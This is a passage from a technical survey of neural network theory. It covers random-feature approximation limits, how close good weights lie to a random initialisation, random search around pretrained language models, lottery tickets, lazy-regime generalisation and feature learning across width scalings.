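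The comparison is not exact, because Ji and colleagues move the hidden weights instead of the output weights, and they average the error over any distribution of inputs, while Liu and colleagues use the uniform one. Still, most of the gap between 10d and 2d appears to have been an artefact of the first proof. Letting the weights move does clearly help on particular functions.

### Rapid oscillation in one dimension

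Random features can fail even with a single input variable if the initial weights are too small for the target. In *How Powerful are Shallow Neural Networks with Bandlimited Random Weights?*, Li, Sonoda and colleagues (2023) drew hidden weights and biases uniformly between −λ and λ, froze them, and trained the output weights of 10,000 neurons with a sigmoid activation, which is a smooth S-shaped function. They fitted 500 points from a target with two bumps on the interval from 0 to 1, and repeated each setting 50 times.

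| Range λ of the random weights | Error, bumps of width 0.05 | Error, bumps of width 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.00000004 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |

*Mean training error relative to the size of the target, for 10,000 neurons.*

An error of 0.92 is hardly better than outputting zero everywhere. Adding neurons does not help when λ is 1, but widening the range does. 200 neurons with λ = 20 fitted the bumps of width 0.05 very well. The researchers also tried a slow curve with a rapid oscillation on top. 10,000 neurons with λ = 1 reproduced the slow curve but missed the oscillation, while 300 neurons with λ = 100 fitted both.

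Li, Sonoda and colleagues interpret this as a limit on what such networks can represent at all, and support it with a lower bound on the error, but this is too strong for sigmoid neurons on a bounded interval. When λ is 1, every neuron is a gently bent line over the interval, so 10,000 of them provide only a few clearly different features. But small differences between neurons with nearly equal weights contain every power of x, and sums of powers can match any continuous function. A good fit therefore exists, with enormous output weights that cancel almost exactly. It can't be found with ordinary computer arithmetic, and it is far from the initialisation.

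ReLU networks avoid part of this problem. Scaling a ReLU neuron's weights and bias down by a factor C has the same effect as scaling its output weight down by C, so a narrow range of hidden weights does not rule out sharp features. Sonoda, Li and colleagues (2020) discuss this exception in an earlier version of the work, *On the Approximation Lower Bound for Neural Nets with Random Weights*, and point out that the output coefficients must then be large.

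### Rapid oscillation in many dimensions

With many inputs, enlarging the output weights no longer helps. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, prove lower bounds on the width that hold for output weights of any size. One of their hard targets, scaled to have a root-mean-square value of 1, is

f(x) = √2 sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ)),

on the cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, with ℓ at most about d/2.

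The proof works by counting dimensions. Each choice of which ℓ of the d coordinates to sum gives a different sine wave. These waves are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages zero over the cube. The m random neurons span at most m dimensions, so their combinations can't be close to most of the waves unless m is comparable with the number of waves. The random weights treat all coordinates alike, so every wave is equally hard to approximate, including the one above.

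For an error of 0.25, the random draw fails at least half the time unless the width is at least a quarter of the number of waves. This minimum width is 63 neurons with 10 inputs and ℓ = 5, and 2.5 × 10²⁸ with 100 inputs and ℓ = 50. A network with free weights can point all its hidden neurons in the direction of the sum and trace the wave with straight segments. Ten segments per period are enough, which takes about 500 neurons.

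The same count applies to a linearised network in which all the weights move. Each neuron then contributes d + 1 features instead of one, which lowers the bound by at most a factor of d + 1, to about 2.5 × 10²⁶. For this target, a proven gap separates networks that stay in the linear regime from those that do not.

Hsu and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the width needed for functions with slope at most L, and the two agree up to a power. Both depend on the number of points with integer coordinates in a d-dimensional ball whose radius is proportional to L/ε. Each point stands for one wave that the network might need. If either d or L/ε is fixed, the number of points grows like a power of the other. It grows exponentially only when both increase together. The powers can still be large. For L/ε = 2, the upper bound on the width grows like d³⁴. The upper bound also uses a weight distribution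 that depends on L, ε and d, but not on the individual target.

### A single neuron as the target

A sine wave with dozens of periods is a demanding target, but a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w* · x + b*), seems about as easy as a nonlinear target can be. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove that random features cannot approximate it efficiently to high accuracy. Their theorem has the following conditions:

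- The inputs x are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, with d above some constant.
- The target's weight vector w* has length d³, and its bias b* is a suitable number of size at most 6d⁴ + 1.
- Each feature is any function of randomly rotated inputs, such as a random neuron or a deep random network, whose size is not exponential in d.
- The mean squared error is at most 1/50.

With probability exponentially close to 1, the number of features times the largest coefficient must then be at least exp(cd)/(200d⁴), where c is an unspecified positive constant. A second version of the theorem covers features of any form, including the tangent features of a network whose hidden weights change, but it proves the bound for at least one target direction rather than for every direction, as the first version does.

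The proof again uses a wave, a zigzag with many periods that Yehudai and Shamir make by adding up 6d² + 1 ReLU neurons that share one direction. If the direction is random, the zigzag has an exponentially small correlation with any function fixed in advance, and so with every random feature. The features therefore cannot approximate the zigzag with moderate coefficients. They could do so if they could approximate every neuron in it with moderate coefficients, so they must fail for at least one neuron.

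In a linearised network, the coefficients are the weight changes divided by √m. If no weight moves by more than 1, the width must therefore be exponential in d, and a network of moderate width would have to move some weight exponentially far. By contrast, Yehudai and Shamir cite proofs that ordinary gradient descent on a single neuron learns such a target efficiently when the inputs are Gaussian.

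Their theorem does not rule out a moderate number of features with exponentially large coefficients. They conjectured that the condition on coefficients was unnecessary. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) removes it by counting dimensions, so the number of features must be exponential however large the coefficients are.

The theorem's allowed mean squared error of 1/50 is much stricter than it looks, because a neuron with weights of length d³ has very large outputs. Dividing the target by d³ gives a neuron with weights of length 1 and an allowed root-mean-square error of 0.14/d³, which is 0.00014 for ten inputs. The theorem therefore does not rule out roughly approximating a single neuron with a moderate number of random features.

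## Near is not the same as common: random search and lottery tickets

Amari's theorem shows that, near almost every random start, a wide enough network has weights that fit the labels. It does not imply that such weights are common there, which would give a random nearby point a fair chance of fitting the labels. It also does not imply that the random network already contains a solution that training only has to uncover.

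### The odds of a random step

Take the linear model in which only the output weights change, so that p equals m, and let r be the length of the minimum-norm correction. Now change each of the p weights by an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation r/√p. The whole step then has a typical length of r, the same as the correction. Its component in the direction of the correction is also Gaussian with standard deviation r/√p. Fitting the labels requires that component to be r, which is √p standard deviations from zero. The probability of a Gaussian value at least that large is about

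e^(−p/2) / √(2πp).

For two inputs at right angles, the error (1, −1) and a width of 10,000, the correction has length 0.024. The probability that a random step of about this length removes the whole error is about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴, and the probability that it removes at least a tenth is about 10⁻²³. A typical step changes the error by about 1%, and is as likely to increase it as to reduce it. Only 2 of the 10,000 independent directions affect the training outputs, so on average 99.98% of the step's squared length has no effect on them.

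Widening the network brings the nearest fit closer but makes a random step of the same length less likely to reach it. To change the error by the required amount, a random step has to be about √p times as long as the correction. In this example, the random step has to be 2.4 long at every width, which is more than the distance from the starting weights to zero. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it never moves the weights in the free directions.

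Longer random steps become less likely to fit the labels as the number of labels grows. Such a step amounts to drawing a new random network, with outputs that vary by order 1. If the outputs at 100 training points varied independently with standard deviation 1, each would land within 0.1 of its label with probability at most 8%, and all 100 would do so with probability at most about 10⁻¹¹⁰, whatever the width.

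The odds are even worse for a real model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters. They estimated that a random draw from its initialisation distribution has a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained model. Their method tends to underestimate this probability, and other draws could be good models without resembling this one, but random sampling is still clearly not a practical way to find a good model.

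### Random search around trained models

Random search can work after pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured this with a quantity they call solution density. It is the probability that adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight improves the model's score on a task by at least a stated margin.

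They set σ to 0.001 and used Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each model they scored 500 perturbed copies on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. This criterion is easy to meet, because a perturbation that only shuffles which questions the model gets right will match or beat the original about half the time. But the share of copies that beat the original by larger margins, such as 5%, also rose with model size.

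The perturbed copies were mostly specialists. Across seven tasks, a copy that ranked high on one often ranked low on another, and the rankings for different tasks agreed less as the models got larger.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. It draws 5,000 perturbations, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. On GSM8K this raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 79.8% to 87.1%, against 83.2% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Part of the gain came from correcting the format of answers. In a breakdown of one such run, the original model had got 12.3% of the test questions wrong, and on another 19.0% it had found the right answer but written it in the wrong format. The same method scored near zero on untrained language models at every size tested.

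### The untrained network in the signal experiment

To find out what pretraining contributes, Gan and Isola repeated the search on a small network that reads part of a curve and predicts the next value. It continues the curve when its predictions are fed back in. They prepared the network in three ways, drew 1,000 perturbations with σ = 0.002 around each version, and looked for perturbed copies that continued a straight line correctly.

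| Preparation | Result of the random search |
|---|---|
| none (random initial weights) | perturbations hardly changed the predictions, and none was good |
| pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines, steps and other curves | perturbations continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct |
| pretraining on straight lines only | the network was already nearly perfect, so there was nothing to gain |

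With two standard initialisations, they also raised σ until the untrained network's predictions varied visibly. None of the variations continued the test curves well.

Gan and Isola's experiment supports their claim that the density of solutions around untrained weights is tiny, which is consistent with Amari's theorem. It can't show that good solutions are far from an untrained initialisation, a conclusion they also draw and one that seems to contradict the theorem, because it tried only random directions. By the calculation above, 1,000 random steps would almost certainly miss a fit well inside the region they searched. Their network may really have had no fit nearby, since its width was fixed and the theorem guarantees one only when the network is wide enough for the data.

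Along any one direction chosen in advance, a random perturbation moves the weights by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ, however many parameters there are. It therefore moves them more than σ in that direction 16% of the time. This suggests that random search works if a push of about σ in one useful direction is enough and movement in all the other directions does little harm. Gan and Isola similarly suggest that pretraining leaves the weights in a broad region of low loss, where a small number of directions matter for any given task.

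In these experiments, "near" means that each weight changes little, even though the total distance is not small. A change of 0.001 per weight adds up to a distance of about 22 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and about 180 in one with 32 billion.

### Two explanations of the thickets

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained most of them without changing the weights. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, and they added a random number to each score. Each set of random numbers stayed fixed for all questions and replaced one perturbed model. They kept the selection and voting steps the same.

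On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this method raised the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while perturbing all the weights under the same conditions reached 74.7%. With 5,000 perturbations each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three. Perturbing the weights of a single layer block also recovered much of the gain on Countdown. For strong models, sampling 50 answers from the unchanged model and taking a majority vote was enough, but weaker models also needed the selection step.

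Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting. They do not rule out useful structure around the pretrained weights. Their result is more relevant to the training method than to solution density, which is measured by scoring each perturbed copy individually. Still, if random changes to the output scores also produce useful variants, a high density is weak evidence that the surrounding weights hold distinct skills.

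Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search on 18 language models in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They drew 300 perturbations at several noise scales, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions and tested them on another. On GSM8K, some of the 20 beat the original in 12 of the 18 models, and the average share that did so across the models was 20%. So random search often, but not always, works on pretrained models of this kind.

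They also offer a reason. They found that they could adapt a model to a task by adding a learned vector, the same for every input, to each layer's output. Averaged over 17 tasks, this matched LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. They then measured how far they could stretch or rotate the vector before its effect faded, and called this range the actualizing region. They tested nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language. Random search found an improved copy of the model for 17% of the model-behaviour pairs in the quarter with the widest regions, and for none in the quarter with the narrowest.

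Gröger and colleagues interpret a successful perturbation as one that happens to land in this region. The correlation is moderate (0.43, in the eight models where the search succeeded at all). The learned vector kept 90% of its effect when rotated by up to 34 degrees, which they describe as fairly wide, but in 1,000 dimensions a uniformly random direction falls within 34 degrees of a given one with probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁴. The explanation can therefore work only if random weight changes shift the layer outputs mainly along a few directions that include the useful ones.

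### Does width make solutions more common?

Widening a network adds solutions, and *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this raises the chance of starting near a minimum. Here "near" means that the loss is at most ε, regardless of distance in weight space.

Wider networks have extra solutions because neurons can be copied. Suppose a network of width m computes the target exactly. A network of width m + 1 can then do the same by using two copies of one neuron. The copies have the same incoming weights and split the original output weight v into αv and (1 − α)v. Every α between 0 and 1 gives the same function, so one solution becomes a line of solutions. Adding a neuron also creates more ways to order the neurons, which multiplies the number of equivalent solutions by m + 1.

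If P_m is the chance that a random network of width m starts with a loss of at most ε, their bound is

P_(m+1) / P_m ≥ 0.156 · S · (m + 1)² · (1 + 1/m)^m · (ε/C)^(1/4).

S is the sum of the absolute output weights of the exact solution. C bounds how fast the loss rises when the incoming weights of the two copies move apart so that their first-order effects cancel. The loss then grows only with the fourth power of the movement, so ε appears with an exponent of 1/4. The right-hand side exceeds 1 when m is large enough for the given ε.

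The derivation makes several assumptions:

- The network has one input and one output, and its weights start uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m.
- The narrower network can represent the target exactly, with weights that fit inside the starting range of the wider one.
- At the narrower network's solutions the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that each solution is an isolated point.
- ε is small enough that the regions around different solutions do not overlap.

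Adding a neuron can multiply the chance many times over and still leave it tiny. Sareen and colleagues' formula for the narrower network reduces to P_m = (πεm/2)^m / √(det H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the solution. For m = 10 and ε = 0.001, with S, C and det H all set to 1 for illustration, the chance is about 10⁻¹⁸. An eleventh neuron multiplies it by at least 8.7.

The argument also covers only one added neuron. Once the network has a spare neuron, its solutions form lines instead of isolated points, so the formula does not apply to adding a second. "Sufficiently wide" here therefore means that the target needs many neurons, not that the network has many more than the target needs. Sareen and colleagues call their analysis an existence result, and it does not show which minima gradient descent reaches.

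### Training inside a random subspace

An intermediate case between taking one random step and training fully is to choose a set of random directions and train freely within them. In the linear model, the exact fits form a flat set of p − n dimensions, so a random subspace through the initialisation almost always meets it once the subspace has at least n dimensions. With two labels and 10,000 parameters, two random directions are enough to contain an exact fit, but that fit is much further from the initialisation than the nearest one in the full parameter space.

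| Random directions available | Distance to the nearest fit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (all) | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.9 |

*Root-mean-square distance for output weights only, width 10,000, two inputs at right angles and the error (1, −1). The starting weights have length about 1.*

With d random directions the distance grows by a factor of about √(p/d), because each one lines up only slightly with the correction.

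Larsen, Fort and colleagues ran this experiment on real image classifiers in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* (2022). They took three convolutional networks with between 20,000 and 273,000 parameters, drew d random directions through the initial weights, and trained only the d coefficients. For any accuracy that was not too high, the chance of reaching it jumped sharply from 0 to 1 as d passed a threshold. The threshold was a small fraction of the number of parameters and rose with the target accuracy. Training all the weights for as few as 4 to 16 steps before drawing the directions lowered the threshold for high accuracies.

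Larsen and colleagues explain the thresholds they measured with Gordon's escape theorem, which describes when a random subspace misses a set on a sphere. They project the set of good weights onto a sphere around the initialisation and measure its squared Gaussian width, which behaves like a number of dimensions. A random subspace is likely to hit the set when the subspace's dimension plus this squared width exceeds the total number of parameters. If the good weights formed a ball whose radius was half the distance from the initialisation to its centre, the squared width would be about a quarter of the number of parameters, so the subspace's dimension would have to be about three quarters of it. The measured thresholds are small, which means that the good weights extend a long way in most directions, as the flat set of fits does in the linear model.

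So good solutions can be easy to reach from a random start by adjusting only a few numbers, even though almost no random point is a solution. Training inside the subspace is still needed to find the values of those numbers.

### Lottery tickets

The idea that a random network already contains its solution goes back to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. They hypothesised that a random network contains a subnetwork, formed by setting some of the weights to zero, that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone for no more steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

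*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum review of this work, describes how Frankle and Carbin found such tickets. They trained the full network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and trained the smaller network again. It learned faster and generalised better than the same subnetwork with fresh random weights. For larger networks, they later had to reset the weights to their values from 1% to 7% of the way through training, so the winning ticket in those networks was not there at the start.

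The lottery ticket hypothesis is about how well a subnetwork trains, and a winning ticket still needs training. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding such subnetworks, but said that their experiments did not test this.

A stronger version of the lottery ticket idea leaves the weights untrained. Researchers at Uber found subnetworks of untrained networks that misread 20% of handwritten digits, compared with 90% for guessing and about 12% for a simple linear classifier. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), a later algorithm called edge-popup found a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 that matches a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

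Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough random network can be pruned to approximate any smaller target network, but their random network had to be wider than the target by a factor that grows like the fourth power of the target's width. Pensia and colleagues reduced that factor to the logarithm of width times depth, using a random network twice as deep as the target. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) puts the requirement at roughly log₂(1/ε) random weights for each target weight, where ε is the allowed error.

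The logarithm comes from the number of subsets, which doubles with each added number. Ten random numbers between −1 and 1 have 1,024 subsets, and for any moderate target, one of the subset sums is usually within a thousandth or two. Ten more numbers give about a million subsets and reduce the error by a factor of several hundred. Pruning can therefore build each target weight by keeping a suitable subset of its random candidates.

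This doesn't make the solution near in Amari's sense, because removing half the weights without regard to their size moves the weight vector by about 71% of its own length, at any width. It also doesn't make solutions common, since a network with p weights has 2^p subnetworks and the algorithm has to use the training data to find a good one. The researchers who found the digit-reading subnetworks suggested thinking of masking (setting chosen weights to zero) as a form of training.

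### Tickets in the linearised network

Online discussions often use a simpler picture, in which some subnetwork is already decent at the task and training strengthens it while suppressing the rest. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who posts as johnswentworth, argued that this was implausible and proposed a replacement based on the tangent kernel results. In his version, each ticket is a function that the linearised network can compute with some change to its weights, rather than a subnetwork. The set of all these functions is the tangent space. The random initial weights fix this set, and training picks a ticket that matches the data.

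Another commenter, p.b., objected that with one example of one kind and a hundred of another, the initial gradient would point almost entirely towards fitting the common kind. Wentworth replied that this applies to a single gradient step. Reaching the fit in one step takes a Newton step, which solves the linear equations exactly and corresponds to many gradient steps.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a direct test, which was to initialise a random network, solve for the lowest loss in its tangent space, and compare the result with ordinary gradient descent on the real network. With squared loss, the tangent-space step means solving one large linear system. A commenter called interstice replied that researchers had already made this comparison for infinitely wide networks, and that the linearised versions generally did somewhat worse. He added that they can't explain feature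 learning, because the functions that individual neurons compute do not change.

Much of the remaining debate was about what it means for a network to contain a dog detector. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to the pruning results and asked why today's networks were not big enough to contain one from the start. Wentworth answered that no neuron in the random network responds reliably to dogs. The pruned circuit responds reliably only after pruning has cut it off from the rest of the network.

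A neuron sums its weighted inputs before applying the activation function, so removing one input can change its response completely. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 1, −1 and −3 outputs 0 when its inputs are 1, 0 and 1, because the weighted sum is −2. Setting the third weight to zero raises the sum to 1, so the neuron outputs 1. The pruned neuron detects "first input but not second", a feature that any strong third input suppresses in the full network. Gradient descent uses only the full network's outputs, so it won't necessarily strengthen this feature.

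Abram Demski pointed out that the theorems need only slightly larger networks, because the number of subnetworks grows about as fast as the number of circuits one might want. He also asked why a single neuron should be the standard, since gradient descent could easily use a weighted combination of neurons. Wentworth accepted that the line was somewhat arbitrary and thought the tangent space was the right place to draw it. Demski then noted that if training stays in the tangent space and ends with a network that recognises dogs, a dog detector was there at the start, as some combination of the network's derivatives.

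Wentworth illustrated why masking is not mere selection by imagining a network with parallel connections of strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on between every pair of neurons. Keeping the right connections produces any total strength, and so any circuit of that size, but it would be odd to say that the original network contained anything useful.

This example also counts against his own proposal. When the Jacobian has independent rows, the tangent space includes an exact fit for every possible list of labels, right or wrong, so the information about dogs comes only from the labels.

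## What nearby solutions cannot do well: generalisation and learned features

Since a nearby fit exists even for random labels, fitting the labels does not guarantee good predictions on new inputs. In the lazy regime there is a formula for those predictions. If the tangent kernel K keeps its starting value, the trained network's output at a new input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σₛ aₛ K(x, xₛ), with a = K⁻¹e,

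where f₀ is the random starting function and e lists the starting errors at the training points. Each training point contributes in proportion to its similarity to x, as measured by the kernel, and the coefficients aₛ make the labels come out exactly. Statisticians call this kernel regression. Take the two ReLU inputs at right angles again, with all weights trained, a start at zero output and both labels equal to 1. The network then outputs 1.11 at the input halfway between them and 0.27 at an input at right angles to both. The labels affect only the coefficients, and training never changes the similarities.

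### Distance and prediction error

For a wide two-layer ReLU network that starts with small weights, Marreddy and Liu restate a 2019 bound by Arora and colleagues. The error on new inputs is at most about

√(2 yᵀK⁻¹y / n).

If the output starts near zero, yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared length of the minimum-norm correction. The generalisation bound is therefore √2 times the distance to the nearest fit, divided by √n. *Learning the gravitational force law and other analytic functions* (2020) uses this bound to show that if yᵀK⁻¹y never exceeds M, about M/ε² examples are enough for an error of ε.

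The bound's usefulness depends on how the distance grows with the number of examples. For the linear target u · x, whose norm in the kernel's function space is 2, the distance never exceeds 2. The bound is then √(8/n), which reaches 0.1 at 800 examples. Suppose instead that the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1, and that only the hidden weights are trained, so that the diagonal entries of K are all 1/2. The average of yᵀK⁻¹y is at least 2n, so the distance grows at least like √(2n), and the bound is at least 2 however many examples there are. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1, so the bound is useless here, as it should be for random labels. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) makes the same calculation for a closely related bound. According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), this measure of complexity also rises on real images as more of the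 labels are corrupted.

Marreddy and Liu apply the bound to labels whose squared component along each eigenvector is c times the squared eigenvalue, the pattern they found in real data. They conclude that the error is at most of order tr K/n, where tr K is the sum of the diagonal entries. This doesn't shrink as n grows, because each diagonal entry stays the same size. But c depends on n. The squared components must add up to n, so if the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to n, c falls at least as fast as 1/n. The distance then stays bounded, and the error bound falls like 1/√n.

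A kernel solution can also fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, explain this "benign overfitting" with polynomial regression. The solution with the smallest norm fits as much of the data as possible with low-degree polynomials, which need small coefficients, and uses high-degree ones sparingly to fit the noise. They note that the result carries over almost unchanged to lazy networks.

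The starting function f₀ is a separate source of error. Training removes it at the training points but only partly between them. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) proves that with ordinary random initialisation, the error on new d-dimensional inputs cannot fall faster than n^(−3/(d+3)). This is the usual rate for estimating a function with 1.5 derivatives, which is about how smooth a random ReLU network is. At this rate, cutting the error tenfold takes about 20,000 times as many examples with 10 input dimensions, and 10²⁶² times as many with 784. Most theory avoids the problem by initialising neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel, so its guarantees apply to an initialisation that practitioners rarely use.

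### The patterns a fixed kernel learns first

A lazy network first removes the error patterns with the largest eigenvalues. For common networks, these patterns are smooth, slowly varying functions. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that eigenvalues fall like a power of the frequency for ReLU and exponentially for smooth activations, so a lazy network with a smooth activation learns rapid oscillations prohibitively slowly. For ReLU, the power depends on the input dimension, so doubling the frequency of an already rapid wave makes training take about 4 times as long with one input and about 2,000 times as long with ten.

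With many input dimensions, polynomial degree plays the role of frequency. A kernel that treats all directions alike learns constants first, then linear functions, then quadratic ones. This order suits low-degree targets. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) proves a nearly optimal error rate for a wide ReLU network on low-degree polynomials over a sphere. The kernel does poorly when the target has a high degree but a simple structure that the kernel cannot exploit.

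### Frozen features

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) defines feature learning as a property of the rule that sets how the weights and learning rate scale with width. A rule admits feature learning if, after some fixed number of training steps on some data, the typical neuron in the last hidden layer changes its response to some input by an amount that does not shrink as the width grows. Equivalently, in the infinite-width limit, training can change the feature kernel, which is the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights.

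Lazy networks fail the test because the factor 1/√m in front of the output limits the change in each neuron's response to about 1/√m. Taking more steps does not help if the number of steps stays fixed as the width m grows.

This rules out a common use of pretraining, in which engineers train a network on a large dataset, discard the output weights and fit new ones for another task. The new fit depends on the old training only through the feature kernel, which training does not change in the lazy limit. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining is no better than a random start in this limit, even if engineers retrain every layer on the second task. They illustrate this with Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word. In the lazy limit the vectors for American cities and states stay essentially random, while in a feature-learning limit the two groups separate.

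### How many examples moving features save

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) compares the two regimes on polynomials of degree k in d inputs. A general polynomial of this kind has about d^k coefficients, so every method needs about d^k examples. Ghorbani and colleagues, cited there, show that a fixed kernel still needs about d^k examples even when the polynomial depends on x only through r directions, with r much smaller than d.

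The dimension count behind the lower bounds on width also explains this result. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, the polynomial patterns of degree exactly four fill a space of about 4.4 million dimensions. When a lazy network's output starts at zero, its trained output is a combination of n functions, one for each training input, and the labels don't affect which functions these are. If the target is a degree-four pattern in a single direction u, n functions chosen in advance can capture at most n/4,400,000 of its squared size, averaged over all possible u. A million examples therefore capture at most 23% of it on average, even though the target is a function of one number. The same argument applies to any kernel chosen without seeing the labels.

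Damian and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn such targets from about d²r + dr^k examples. Their training procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract the best linear fit from the labels.
2. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay strong enough to erase their starting values completely.
3. Redraw the biases at random and train only the output weights.

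After the second step, each neuron's weights are a multiple of its gradient. For Gaussian inputs, this gradient is approximately the neuron's old weight vector multiplied by H, the target's average matrix of second derivatives. Because the target is constant in every irrelevant direction, multiplying by H removes all components of the weights except those in the r relevant directions. The neurons therefore end up pointing in directions along which the target varies. About r^k neurons are enough, so the width does not depend on d. For a second task that uses the same directions, fitting new output weights takes only about r^k examples.

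The theorem requires H to have rank r so that it reveals every relevant direction. The target z³ − 3z, where z = u · x, violates this condition. Its second derivative, 6z, averages to zero, so the gradient step finds no signal. Damian and colleagues argue that gradient training needs at least d^(k/2) examples for targets that violate the condition. They call the argument heuristic because it models gradients as correlations between the labels and chosen functions, with errors that an adversary could pick.

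Later work found a way around this limit. The squared label (z³ − 3z)² does have an average curvature along u, since its correlation with z² − 1 is 36. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) reports that networks can learn polynomials in one direction from about d examples by using higher-order terms in the gradient. Reusing the same examples in more than one step is one way to obtain these terms.

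*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to several directions, again with about d examples, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. It replaces H with the average of x xᵀ weighted by the slope of the loss at zero output, so a suitable loss can bring out directions that the squared loss misses. Each training step on the hidden layer roughly multiplies every neuron's weights by an estimate of this matrix from the data. Hidden-layer training has to stop after an intermediate number of steps, because too few leave the neurons full of sampling noise and too many turn them all towards the strongest direction.

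| Learner | Examples | Main conditions | 100 inputs, 2 directions, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d^k | none on the target's structure | 100,000,000 |
| Damian and colleagues | d²r + dr^k | Gaussian inputs, H has rank r | 21,600 |
| Damian and colleagues, second task | r^k | same directions as the first task | 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | d | Gaussian inputs, loss reveals all directions at once | 100 |

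*Constants, logarithms and smaller factors left out; the constants can depend strongly on r and k.*

For some targets, a network can learn the relevant directions only one after another. In x₁ + x₁x₂, it first finds x₁ from the linear term, and once it has x₁ the second term is linear in x₂. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) summarises results showing that, when training uses each example once, the number of examples needed is governed by the leap, which is the largest jump in degree between stages. Zhang and colleagues exclude targets that still have such stages after the best choice of loss, and it is unclear how to extend their proof to these targets.

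All the gains in the table require Gaussian inputs and training the layers separately. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removes the need for Gaussian inputs for a different class of targets, settling an open question Feldman and colleagues posed the same year. The input consists of m blocks of m² bits each (m here counts blocks, not neurons). Each block has a hidden condition, such as "bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off", and the label is +1 if at least one block meets its condition. A fixed set of features must contain at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c, for a linear classifier on them to represent every such rule. A two-layer ReLU network learns the rules under every input distribution in time of order exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithms in the exponent.

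Barzilai's algorithm takes one gradient step on the hidden weights, with noise in the biases, and then trains the output weights. After the step, a few neurons each count the bits in their block that differ from the same bit in every example in a small group of positives. This count is evidence about the hidden condition. Such neurons are rare, so the network has to be extremely wide. The theorem compares running time with the number of features and does not show that the algorithm needs fewer examples. The division into blocks is also built into the architecture rather than learned. With constants ignored and an allowed error of 10%, m^(2/3) times the squared logarithm falls below m only at about 10⁸ blocks, so the result shows what is possible in principle.

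### Infinite width without laziness

A very wide network need not be lazy. Yang and Hu classify networks by how three things are set at each width: the constant factors in front of the weights, the variance of the initial weights, and the learning rate. They discard choices that make the outputs blow up or never change. In the infinite-width limit, every remaining choice gives either feature learning, as in the mean-field scaling, or kernel regression, as in the tangent-kernel scaling, but not both. Yang and Hu also propose the maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, which lets every layer move as much as it can without blowing up.

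For one hidden layer, the scalings compare as follows.

| Scaling | Output | Starting size of v and w | Learning rate | Starting output | Change in a neuron's input | At m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) | 1/√m and 1 | 1/m | 1 | 1/m^(3/2) | 0.000001 |
| Tangent kernel | (1/√m) Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/√m | 0.01 |
| Mean-field | (1/m) Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) | 1 and 1 | m | 1/√m | 1 | 1 |
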